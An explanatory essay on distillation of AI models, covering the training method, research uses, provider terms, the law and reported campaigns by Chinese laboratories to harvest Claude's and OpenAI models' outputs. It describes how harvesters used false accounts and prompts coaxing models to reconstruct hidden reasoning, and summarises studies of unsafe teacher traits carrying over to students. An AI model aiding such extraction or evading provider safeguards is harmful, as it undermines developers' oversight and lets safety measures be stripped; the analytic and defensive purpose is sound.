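# Distillation and independent AI research: where an assistant provider should draw the line

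## What distillation is, and what research with an AI assistant involves

Distillation is training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually more capable, and the aim is usually to get much of its ability into a model that costs less to run. Anyone who can ask an AI assistant questions can save the answers and use them as training data, so the companies that offer assistants, directly or through a programming interface (API), forbid customers to train competing models on them. These providers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

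Many of the same customers also do machine-learning (ML) research. They use the assistant to fix their training code, write data for small models and grade other models' answers, and some of them study the assistant itself. In a provider's logs, this can look much like copying. Where should a provider draw the line between research and copying, and should it build that line into the assistant at all?

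The copying that providers object to is called a "distillation attack". Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses the term for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that copy one model's abilities into another without the developer's permission, often through fraudulent accounts. "Harvesting" is a plainer word for one part of this, gathering a model's outputs in bulk and without permission to train a competitor. The word distinguishes the conduct from the training method, which is the same whoever uses it.

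### How distillation works

Distillation has a technical meaning and a loose one, and Lambert covers both in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant). The technical meaning goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, and the student model learns to match all of the teacher model's probabilities. This "white-box" form requires access to the teacher's internals. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out, APIs do not expose what it needs, so customers get only text. The loose, "black-box" meaning is training a weaker model on a stronger model's text, which Quanta Magazine called "an almost Socratic approach". This is what people mean when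 they say that one company distils from another.

The black-box procedure has three steps. The developer chooses prompts that cover the skill the student should acquire. Then the developer sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, often discarding those that are wrong or badly formed. What results, in the notation of *SODA* (2026), is a set of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each a prompt with the teacher's response. The last step is fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the teacher's answer, one token at a time. For a prompt s and a teacher's answer u of J tokens, training minimises

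loss = −Σⱼ log p(uⱼ | s, u₁, …, uⱼ₋₁), summed over j = 1 to J,

where p is the student's probability for the next token. Lambert derives this as an approximation. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible answers, but there are exponentially many of those, so the procedure substitutes a single answer that the teacher actually gave. A stored answer therefore carries much less information than white-box access would, which is one reason why people who distil from text collect so much of it.

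Lambert lists Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 reasoning dataset, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average text per prompt grew from roughly 200 tokens to more than 8,000.

Training on a large number of a teacher model's answers does not guarantee a good student model. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research collected the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts and used them to fine-tune small open models, whose weights anyone can download. On a 500-prompt test judged by another OpenAI model, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 44.0 to 47.6, while the teacher scored 51.7. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters rose only from 50.0 to 50.6, and on a second test it scored slightly worse than before.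 The team's own method raised the Qwen model to 52.1 on the first test. It trains a second network to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewards the student for answers that this network classifies as the teacher's.

The teacher's final answers are the simplest thing to copy, but a developer who wants the student to reason will prefer the reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before answering. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) notes that small students often struggle to absorb long traces from much stronger teachers. A capable student, however, can gain a lot from them. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports Anthropic tests in which a student trained on full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8% when trained on summarised traces.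 Providers now mostly hide or summarise traces, and harvesters try to recover them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek sent prompts asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

A teacher can also supply scores instead of text, so its prose need not enter the student's training set. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a task has no checkable solution, the grader can use a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. One of Lambert's examples asks for obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, with a hard rule that there be exactly five and a softer criterion that the text hold the reader's interest. Lambert estimates that a judgement costs under a cent from a model and one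 to ten dollars or more from a person.

Anthropic found rubric grading among DeepSeek's requests too. People disagree about how much such grading helps a rival. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert (natolambert) argues that grading with the strongest models is too expensive for the little it adds, and that distillation helps most earlier, when fine-tuning on traces first introduces the reasoning behaviour.

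### An ordinary method

Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the leading laboratories rely heavily on it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reviews their technical reports. Google distilled Gemma 3 from a larger Google model, and Alibaba distilled its small Qwen3 models from larger ones in about a tenth of the computing time that reinforcement learning would have taken. DeepSeek trained several specialist models in separate domains, then distilled them into one model, DeepSeek-V4. Nvidia did the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten teachers. In these newer methods, the student writes and the teacher scores every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives a single score for a whole attempt. This more detailed feedback makes training faster, but it requires the teacher's probabilities, so it suits a laboratory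 working with its own models or with open ones.

Developers also distill from other organizations' models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes Nemotron as distilled in large part from Chinese open models, and the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, as distilled from a mix of open and closed models. It also quotes Elon Musk's court testimony. Asked whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI, he answered, "Partly." A provider can therefore infer very little from the method alone about who is using it or why.

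### What researchers do with an assistant

The most common use is probably fixing code. A training loop feeds a model batches of data, measures its error and adjusts its weights, and it can go wrong without crashing. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025), an Allen Institute report on a model that turns documents into clean text, describes two such faults. The data loader silently skipped every blank page, so the model never saw one in training and, when given one in use, produced text that wasn't there. The prompts also put image and text in a different order in training than in use, and the release that corrected this gained three points on the team's benchmark. An assistant can look for such faults by reading the code.

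Benchmarks produce far more traffic. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained 18 small student models and tested each on 6,884 questions from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, for a total of about 124,000 answers, not counting their other tests. They ran open models, so no provider had to serve the requests. A group that put the same questions to a commercial assistant seven times, to see how much its score varies, would send about 48,000 prompts.

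Researchers also use assistants to write training data and to grade model outputs. Chi and colleagues saved a copy of each student model every 50 steps over about 2,400 steps and chose the best copy partly by GPT-4o's scores. Testing every copy from one training run on the 500 prompts of the main test would take 24,000 gradings. A grading request looks the same whether researchers report the score in a results table or use it as a reward in training.

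Other research examines how the assistant itself behaves and what it passes on. Its behaviour varies from one answer to the next, so measuring it takes many answers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 answers, 100 to each of 50 prompts, to measure how often one model names a given animal as its favourite.

### Five cases

The following cases cover most of the range:

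- (a) A student asks an assistant to debug a training loop.
- (b) A university group sends an assistant 50,000 benchmark prompts and scores the answers.
- (c) A team uses an assistant to make synthetic data, meaning training data that a model helped to generate, for a small document-conversion model.
- (d) A safety group trains a small open model on an assistant's transcripts, to study which of the assistant's traits carry over.
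- (e) A rival laboratory collects millions of answers through false accounts to train its own general model.

The student in case (a) and the rival in case (e) are easy to decide. People who disagree about nearly everything else here would help the student and block the rival. Anthropic has restricted ML work more than most, but it writes in the system card (the safety report) for its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 that its limits on frontier model development, the building of the most capable general models, should not affect most AI research. Interconnects objects to the phrase "distillation attack", but still calls what a few Chinese laboratories did jailbreaking or abuse and argues that it should be stopped.

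The benchmark group in case (b) does not train a model, but it holds 50,000 prompts paired with the assistant's answers, about the size of the Alpaca dataset. The provider cannot tell from the requests whether the group will publish a score and delete the file or later fine-tune a model on it.

Case (c) closely resembles the way the Allen Institute built the first version of its converter. Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025), in *olmOCR*, had GPT-4o transcribe about 260,000 document pages, then fine-tuned an open model of 7 billion parameters on the transcripts. They say openly that they distilled a larger model to make conversion cheaper. Theirs converts a million pages for under $190, about one thirty-second of GPT-4o's price. For the second version, Claude Sonnet 4 rebuilt 2,186 pages as web pages, at about 12 cents each. Software turned those into 30,381 pass-or-fail tests, and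 the model being trained was rewarded for the share it passed. Claude supplied the material for the tests but neither answered them for the model nor graded it.

It is unclear whether the result counts as a competing model. It cannot hold a conversation, but it replaces paid calls to GPT-4o for one task, and on the team's own benchmark the second version scored 82.4 against GPT-4o's 68.9. Its stated use is to extract text from documents for training language models, the systems that providers worry about. Interconnects raises the further question of whether a new language model trained on that text would be distilled from GPT, and there is no obvious point at which later models would stop counting as distilled.

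The safety group in case (d) is distilling in the full sense, because it studies distillation. Tang and Yen made two versions of one open teacher, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Both versions answered the same ordinary science and knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen trained students only on the correct answers. In a separate test of decisions, a Qwen student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided the harmful option 59% of the time, compared with 31% for a student of the harm-accepting teacher. The amount of data also matters in such work. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the teacher had instructions to be evil but produced only off-topic data, and the share of unsafe answers from its students rose from 2.0% to 33.7% as the data grew.

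It is not settled how robust these effects are. Nief and colleagues, whose students learned from strings of numbers, found that a preference for wolves appeared in half of one student's answers and mostly vanished when they removed the system prompt used in training. Transfer disappeared when they used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources. They used open teachers, as did Tang and Yen, so neither result shows what a commercial assistant passes on. Finding that out requires many of the assistant's own transcripts. The students in *Imprinting* generally got better at the exam as well, so the safety group cannot claim that its experiment copies no ability.

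These cases can't be told apart by the number of requests. Chi and colleagues collected more answers from GPT-5-Chat than the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and the document converter needed even more. (Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, may well have had permission, but a count of requests would not reveal that.) The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 totaled over 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, a small fraction of what the benchmark group sends from one account.

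The subject of a request is, if anything, a worse way to identify distillation. A rule against ML topics would block the student debugging a training loop, who asks about ML in every message, but miss most of the prompts used for distillation. The largest campaign in Anthropic's account targeted coding and tool use, and one typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst.

Whether someone trains on the outputs seems a better test because it separates the benchmark group from the rival, but it also groups the document converter and the safety experiment with the rival, and it is hard to apply when the assistant supplies only grades or exam questions. The cases differ mostly in who is asking, whether they had permission, whether they hid who they were, and what they built with the answers. Little of this information appears in the text of a request.

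### Where a provider can act

A provider's assistant policy consists of its rules on what the assistant will help with and the means of enforcing them. Customers accept the rules as part of the terms when they sign up. The provider then checks who the customer is, who pays, and whether hundreds of accounts are acting in coordination. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because harvesters most often used those routes to set up false accounts. The people in cases (b) to (d) would tend to use the same routes.

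Once a customer has access, the provider can examine their requests. A request classifier is a model that reads requests or conversations and flags those that seem to fall in a restricted category. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 lists distillation attempts and the acceleration of frontier AI development as separate categories. The second covers work such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems and chip design. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable model, which is called fallback, and the user gets a notice. The API refuses flagged requests by default and gives a reason.

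The provider can also change what it sends back. *DistillGuard* (2026) groups such defences into perturbing answers, poisoning them to spoil a student model's training, and throttling, and finds them generally insufficient to prevent distillation. Summarising the reasoning trace is another such change. These changes reach honest customers as well as harvesters, and a provider may or may not tell customers about them.

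The last opportunity comes after a suspected student model is released, when the provider can test it for traces of the teacher. One such trace is a watermark, a statistical or behavioural mark placed in the teacher's outputs beforehand. With this test, the provider examines the model itself and doesn't have to guess a user's intentions from a prompt. However, *RAPID* (2026), which concerns image generators, cautions that ordinary watermarks may not survive fine-tuning. The copy is also already in use by the time the provider can test it.

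## What providers' terms forbid and what the law supports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google word their bans on competing models differently, and the wording decides how much ordinary research falls under them.

### The clauses

Three Anthropic documents restrict the use of its services to develop or train AI models. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individuals who use the Claude app or a personal subscription. They forbid using the service to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Businesses and anyone with an API key accept the *Commercial Terms of Service* instead, where the matching clause covers only "competing AI models" and Anthropic can approve exceptions. The *Usage Policy* applies to both groups and forbids them to "use outputs to train an AI model" without prior authorisation. Its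 current version dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document.

The usage policy's rule does not include the word "competing", and the commercial terms incorporate the usage policy. A business customer who trains a model that doesn't compete with anything Anthropic sells can therefore comply with the commercial clause and still break the policy. It is easy to add the word by accident. The ConductAtlas summary, which a language model wrote, describes the rule as covering "other AI models" in one place and "competing AI models" in another.

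OpenAI's ban is narrower. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), for individuals, forbid using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Its *Business Terms* contain nearly the same ban for companies and developers, and its Services Agreement of May 2025 spells out an exception. Customers may train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they don't distribute or sell those models, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid service. An academic who trains a classifier on GPT's labels and then posts the weights online loses the exception and has to argue that the classifier doesn't compete with OpenAI.

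Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which are for professional developers, forbid using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services". They also forbid attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models. xAI's and OpenAI's enterprise agreements make customers responsible for what their affiliates do with the service, so a company can't avoid responsibility by having a subsidiary collect the outputs.

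These bans cover much more than distillation. Anthropic and Google forbid using their services to build a competitor, and OpenAI forbids using output, including code, to do so. A rival laboratory that asks Claude to repair its data loader breaks Anthropic's clause just as one that copies a million answers does, because the clause depends on the product the customer is building.

### The five cases under these clauses

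Taken literally, Anthropic's consumer clause forbids four of the five reference cases, and a neighbouring rule forbids the fifth. The clause covers using Claude to develop "any" machine-learning model, so it applies to the student in case (a), even though Claude only fixed a training loop and none of its text became training data. It also applies to the document converter, the safety experiment and the rival's system, which are all models. The benchmark group in case (b) trains nothing, but Anthropic also bans automated access by consumers unless they use an API key, so a script that feeds 50,000 prompts to the Claude app is a breach. With an API key, the group comes under the commercial terms and avoids this breach.

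It is hard to believe that Anthropic means to forbid case (a). A more sensible reading treats training a model as one example of building a competing product, so the clause forbids training only when the model competes. The commercial terms support this reading because they include the word "competing". A lawyer on the other side would reply that Anthropic included the word in one contract and left it out of the other on purpose. Courts often resolve this kind of doubt against whoever drafted a standard contract, but Anthropic's commercial terms try to exclude that rule by treating neither party as the drafter.

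The table applies four of the texts to the five cases, as literally as possible.

| Case | Anthropic, consumer terms | Anthropic, usage policy | Anthropic, commercial clause alone | OpenAI, business agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Student debugging | Forbids | Unclear, since the repaired code is an output | Allows | Allows |
| (b) Benchmark group | Forbids automated use of the app | Allows | Allows | Allows |
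| (c) Document converter | Forbids | Requires authorisation | Depends on whether it competes | Depends on whether it competes |
| (d) Safety experiment | Forbids | Requires authorisation | Probably allows, if unreleased | Probably allows, if unreleased |
| (e) Rival laboratory | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

Anthropic's customer guidance, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, doesn't resolve the differences. It first bans training models without written permission, then allows models that don't compete with Anthropic's, such as tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation and information extraction. Its list of prohibited uses includes general-purpose chatbots, models for open-ended text generation, and "using Outputs as training targets". But training a sentiment classifier on Claude's labels also uses outputs as training targets, so the page contradicts itself unless that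 last item covers only competing models.

By this guidance, the converter in case (c) is probably acceptable, because it extracts information from documents. The safety group in case (d) is probably in breach, because the small model it trains on Claude's transcripts is a chatbot. Anthropic's two reasons for the ban seem to support the opposite result. The first is that copies lack Claude's safeguards and run where Anthropic can't monitor them, and the second is that customers shouldn't use Anthropic's investment to build rivals. Neither reason has much force against a small model that a safety group studies and never releases. The second has more force against the converter, which replaces paid calls to a commercial model.

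### Terms as researchers meet them

Researchers in other fields have to make similar guesses. For *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. They listed every clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, in a table, then added any clauses that appeared only in the other companies' terms. Their summary has 15 categories of restriction. Anthropic has terms in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7.

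Those counts favour Anthropic and OpenAI, because the categories came from those two companies' documents. They also don't show how detailed the rules are, since a category can hold a page of examples or one vague sentence. Google covers many categories with only a few clauses in each, and it spreads its terms over several documents, so Davidson and colleagues had trouble working out which ones applied to Gemini. All five companies have rules on platform abuse, and Anthropic now places its ban on training with outputs under that heading.

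Most of the grey areas Davidson and colleagues describe are in security research and the social sciences. OpenAI requires its approval for national security work, but the researchers found no direct link for requesting it. OpenAI's limits on profiling could also block studies that connect people's online behaviour with their personality. Several providers ban impersonation or deception, but psychologists sometimes deceive participants, for instance about whether they are talking to a person. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Davidson and colleagues think this could affect research on sentiment, although Anthropic's guidance lists sentiment analysis among the permitted uses of outputs.

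Two of the problems affect machine-learning researchers directly. Trying to break a model's guardrails violates the terms even when the aim is to report the weakness. The terms may also bar a company building its own AI system from using a commercial model as a benchmark, which would complicate case (b) if a start-up ran the test instead of a university.

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight, modelled on academic licences for software and datasets. They did not interview researchers, so their paper identifies what the terms could obstruct but does not establish how much research they have stopped.

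### Loose enforcement

Enforcement doesn't make the clauses much clearer. The cases providers publicise are large campaigns, such as the ones Anthropic reported in February 2026. Meanwhile, the Allen Institute team and Chi and colleagues published the names of the OpenAI models they used as teachers. Some of these researchers may have had permission, but researchers don't usually publish what they expect a company to punish.

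Providers probably enforce their terms more often than the public record shows. A closed account leaves no public trace, and Anthropic and OpenAI both send most contract disputes to private arbitration. Courts are therefore unlikely to issue many rulings on what "competing" means.

Researchers can't safely treat this tolerance as permission. Under OpenAI's terms, failing to enforce a rule does not waive the company's right to enforce it later. Anthropic may suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A cautious group will ask for written permission, or will train on an open model and give up on studying the commercial one, while a less cautious group will use the best teacher available and publish first. Anthropic's usage policy lists programmes through which security and life-science researchers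 can apply for adjusted safeguards, but it lists no equivalent for people who want to train on outputs.

Compliance also takes work because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, someone at each institution has to read every service's terms and reread them whenever they change. A harvester who has already lied about who they are does none of this, so the clauses burden most the people who would have been easy to deal with anyway.

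### Copyright and patents

Companies and politicians often call unauthorised distillation theft. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that this is a mistake. A distiller doesn't break into the developer's systems or download the model's weights. To call it theft, a provider would have to identify property that the distiller took, and distillation doesn't fit well under the usual kinds of intellectual property.

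Copyright might protect a model's software, but a distiller sees only the model's answers, and US law requires a copyrighted work to have a human author. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which the court confirmed that requirement, and *Lotus v. Borland*, in which a court treated a program's menu structure as a "method of operation" that copyright does not cover. A student model that learns to reason like Claude appears to be learning a method more than copying a text.

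Providers face a further difficulty because their contracts assign to customers whatever rights the provider has in outputs. Anthropic makes the assignment conditional on compliance with its terms, so it could argue that someone who harvested outputs in breach of them never received those rights. But it would first have to show that it had any rights to assign, and its terms leave that open by adding the words "if any".

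Monash Lens responds to the objection that a rival shouldn't get the benefit of a developer's enormous spending for the price of an API subscription. It cites *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, in which the US Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not create a copyright. It also compares distillation to reverse engineering, which courts allowed in *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix* because the companies wanted the functional parts of a rival's software. The comparison helps someone who had lawful access to the model much more than someone who used a false account. A copyright ruling also doesn't cancel a contractual promise not to reverse-engineer.

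Patents protect functional methods, so in principle they suit AI better. But a patent holder must publish how the invention works, which developers are reluctant to do. Collecting a model's answers also doesn't amount to using a patented method, and according to Sokhansanj, the leading laboratories have not claimed that it does.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret claims are harder to assess. A model's weights and training methods qualify as trade secrets because they are valuable and the developer guards them, but its ordinary answers do not, because anyone with an account can get them. It is unclear whether someone who collects enough of those answers, by devious enough means, has obtained a trade secret.

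Providers can point to *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a US appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of life-insurance quotes from a website. The quotes were online, but the defendant had allegedly taken enough of the database behind them to threaten the plaintiff's business. Sokhansanj replies that the case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code, and that distillation involves neither. This seems right for a model's weights, which can't be reproduced from its answers the way a database can be reproduced from enough quotes. A provider would have to persuade a court that the model's behaviour is itself the secret, even though it sells that behaviour to the public.

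Providers have a better case when distillers target material that the providers deliberately hide. Sokhansanj accepts that the analysis would change if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, records of an agent's actions or token-level probabilities, but finds no evidence that they have. DeepSeek's prompts asking for imagined reasoning come close, but they produce new text rather than the original trace. If someone recovered real traces, the provider's effort to hide them would help its case, because trade secret law requires owners to take reasonable measures to keep their information secret.

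Monash Lens is less confident than Sokhansanj and regards the boundary as unsettled, because trade-secret law depends on how someone acquired the information, and mass querying is neither espionage nor ordinary use. There is little case law. Sokhansanj reports that one recent suit included a trade-secret claim based on jailbreaking, but observers thought the claim highly questionable and the parties settled before a court ruled on it.

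### Breach of contract

Harvesting usually breaks the provider's terms. That gives the provider good grounds to close the account, which it can do without a court, but it is a poor reason to call the harvester a thief. Sokhansanj argues that if every breach of the terms were theft, the word would have no limit. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid sharing a login, and OpenAI's forbid presenting output as human-written. A student who hands in a ChatGPT essay as their own work has broken a contract and perhaps a university rule, but has not stolen the model.

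Contract claims are also hard to win against the people who matter most. A contract binds only those who accepted it. If a customer posts a file of Claude's answers online, Anthropic can pursue the customer for helping someone else build a competitor, but it has no contract with a stranger who downloads the file and trains on it. And when someone collects answers through proxies and many small accounts, the provider has to prove who did it, which accounts they used and what measurable harm resulted, which Monash Lens treats as a problem of evidence as much as of law.

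The damages may also be small. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, neither side can recover lost profits, and most liability is capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A customer that spent $1 million harvesting answers would owe at most another $1 million, unless a court set the cap aside because of the fraud. Under OpenAI's agreement, by contrast, a customer who breaks the use restrictions can owe indirect losses, and wilful misconduct removes the overall cap. Both companies can also ask a court to order the conduct to stop, though such an order would have little effect on a company the court can't reach.

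### False accounts and computer-fraud law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, gives providers a more promising claim, but only against some customers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not merely when they have an improper purpose. On this reading, a researcher who trains a model on outputs from an account in her own name may be breaking her contract, but she isn't committing computer fraud.

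The legal position changes when someone gets around a barrier. Providers often cut off accounts that appear to be used for distillation, and Sokhansanj argues that users who return through false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies could face civil or even criminal liability. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

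That precedent doesn't fit every harvester. The defendants in *Cuomo* reached records that were closed to them, while someone who opens an account under an invented name reaches the same model as any paying customer. A defence lawyer would argue that this person bypassed no barrier to access. That defence is much weaker for a company that the provider has banned and that returns under another name. So the CFAA may cover part of case (e), but it hardly applies to cases (a) to (d) as long as the people in them use honest accounts and stay within their access.

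### Proposals for new law

The US government has so far concentrated on foreign distillation campaigns. In April 2026 the White House warned in a memorandum of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would allow sanctions. Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation.

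He is more worried about proposals to treat distillation as trade-secret theft under laws such as the Economic Espionage Act. A definition written for Chinese laboratories could end up being used in private lawsuits in the United States, possibly against people like the document-conversion team. He also thinks it unfair for developers to gain broad rights over what others learn from their models, because they built those models on open-source software, published research and other people's writing. Anthropic itself may train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out.

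Sokhansanj would rather help the laboratories share information about fraudulent accounts and proxy networks. Because competitors who share this information could violate antitrust law, he proposes guidance or a narrow safe harbour. An existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information offered a model, but when he wrote in July 2026, Congress had extended it only to 30 September.

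The best argument for going further is national security. If export controls keep advanced chips from a country while its laboratories use an API to acquire the abilities those chips would have helped them develop, then private lawsuits are the wrong tool, and Monash Lens agrees that the question becomes one of public law. It is uncertain how much ability laboratories gain this way. Sokhansanj notes that Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to Moonshot (3.4 million) or MiniMax (13 million), though DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. He wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to measure whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities or strips away safeguards, and would accept stronger measures if distillation does either.

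## The case for acting only against harvesting campaigns

One view is that a provider should act against harvesting campaigns and leave research alone. Harvesting is wrong, on this view, because someone secretly extracts a model's abilities on a large scale through coordinated accounts. The subject of the requests doesn't matter, so the provider has no reason to interfere when a customer with an honest account asks about training loops or chip design.

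The providers' own definitions supply much of the case for this view, although Anthropic also restricts help with frontier model development. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, defines illicit distillation, much as the company defines a distillation attack, as a covert, unauthorised campaign on an industrial scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives a broader definition: "the systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning" to help build or improve another.

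The difference matters for two of the five reference cases. The document-conversion team and the safety group hide nothing and collect far less than a campaign does, so neither meets Anthropic's definition. OpenAI's definition requires neither secrecy nor great scale, so both groups would meet it if they lacked permission. Anthropic's wording is therefore better for a rule meant to stop harvesting but spare research.

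OpenAI's usage policies, revised on 20 November 2026, come closer to that. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), they forbid customers to use OpenAI's models to write training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data, when the aim is an AI that would replace OpenAI's. The ban also covers middlemen who do this for someone else and train nothing themselves. But it depends on what the customer is building, not on whether the customer is hiding.

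A rule about conduct also spares the provider from having to judge whether a piece of research is worthwhile or dangerous. Stolen payment cards, false names and accounts that act in unison are evidence of fraud whatever the prompts are about.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so laboratories in China mostly go through resellers. The resellers open accounts in bulk under false identities, often with stolen cards or stolen API keys. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing the harvesting with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

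The three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February 2026 wanted different things. DeepSeek wanted reasoning and grading, and it also asked for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from them. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, wanted coding, tool use, data analysis and computer vision. MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

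Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A fraud investigator would collect much the same evidence, and none of it depends on whether the prompts concerned machine learning. But Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

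The September report added four companies and much higher counts.

| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
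| MiniMax | 13 million | No count; ran a resale service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times February's total. The increase doesn't measure growth, because the periods differ and Anthropic's detection may have improved. Anthropic's view of a single campaign has also changed considerably. In July, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million interactions over six weeks, through 25,000 accounts, to Alibaba.

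Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, which a busy coding agent could also produce. Alibaba wanted Claude's reasoning on software engineering and other long tasks, and used it in training several generations of its Qwen models.

Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant to help develop internal infrastructure, reinforcement learning environments and new model architectures. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs. A topic-based rule would restrict these subjects, but the two cases are a good argument for the conduct view. By closing the fraudulent accounts, a provider ends the research help along with the harvesting, without having to decide which questions about model architecture are too sensitive to answer.

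Other cases are harder to reconcile with this view. Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, passed Claude's answers off as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. DeepSeek did something similar. Because the prompts came from people doing real work, their text might not look like harvesting. Anthropic could still act against the false accounts, but it had no such option with SenseTime, which bought transcripts from suppliers that had logged the exchanges of people using Claude through intermediaries. A company that buys such transcripts doesn't need an account with Anthropic.

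### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

OpenAI's September account describes a much smaller operation, aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July and counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

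The average user sent four prompts over those two days, so a limit on requests per account would have caught few users, if any. The campaign was recognizable by its coordination and its attempt to obtain something OpenAI withholds. The 16,000 figure is for attempts, and OpenAI has not said how many succeeded.

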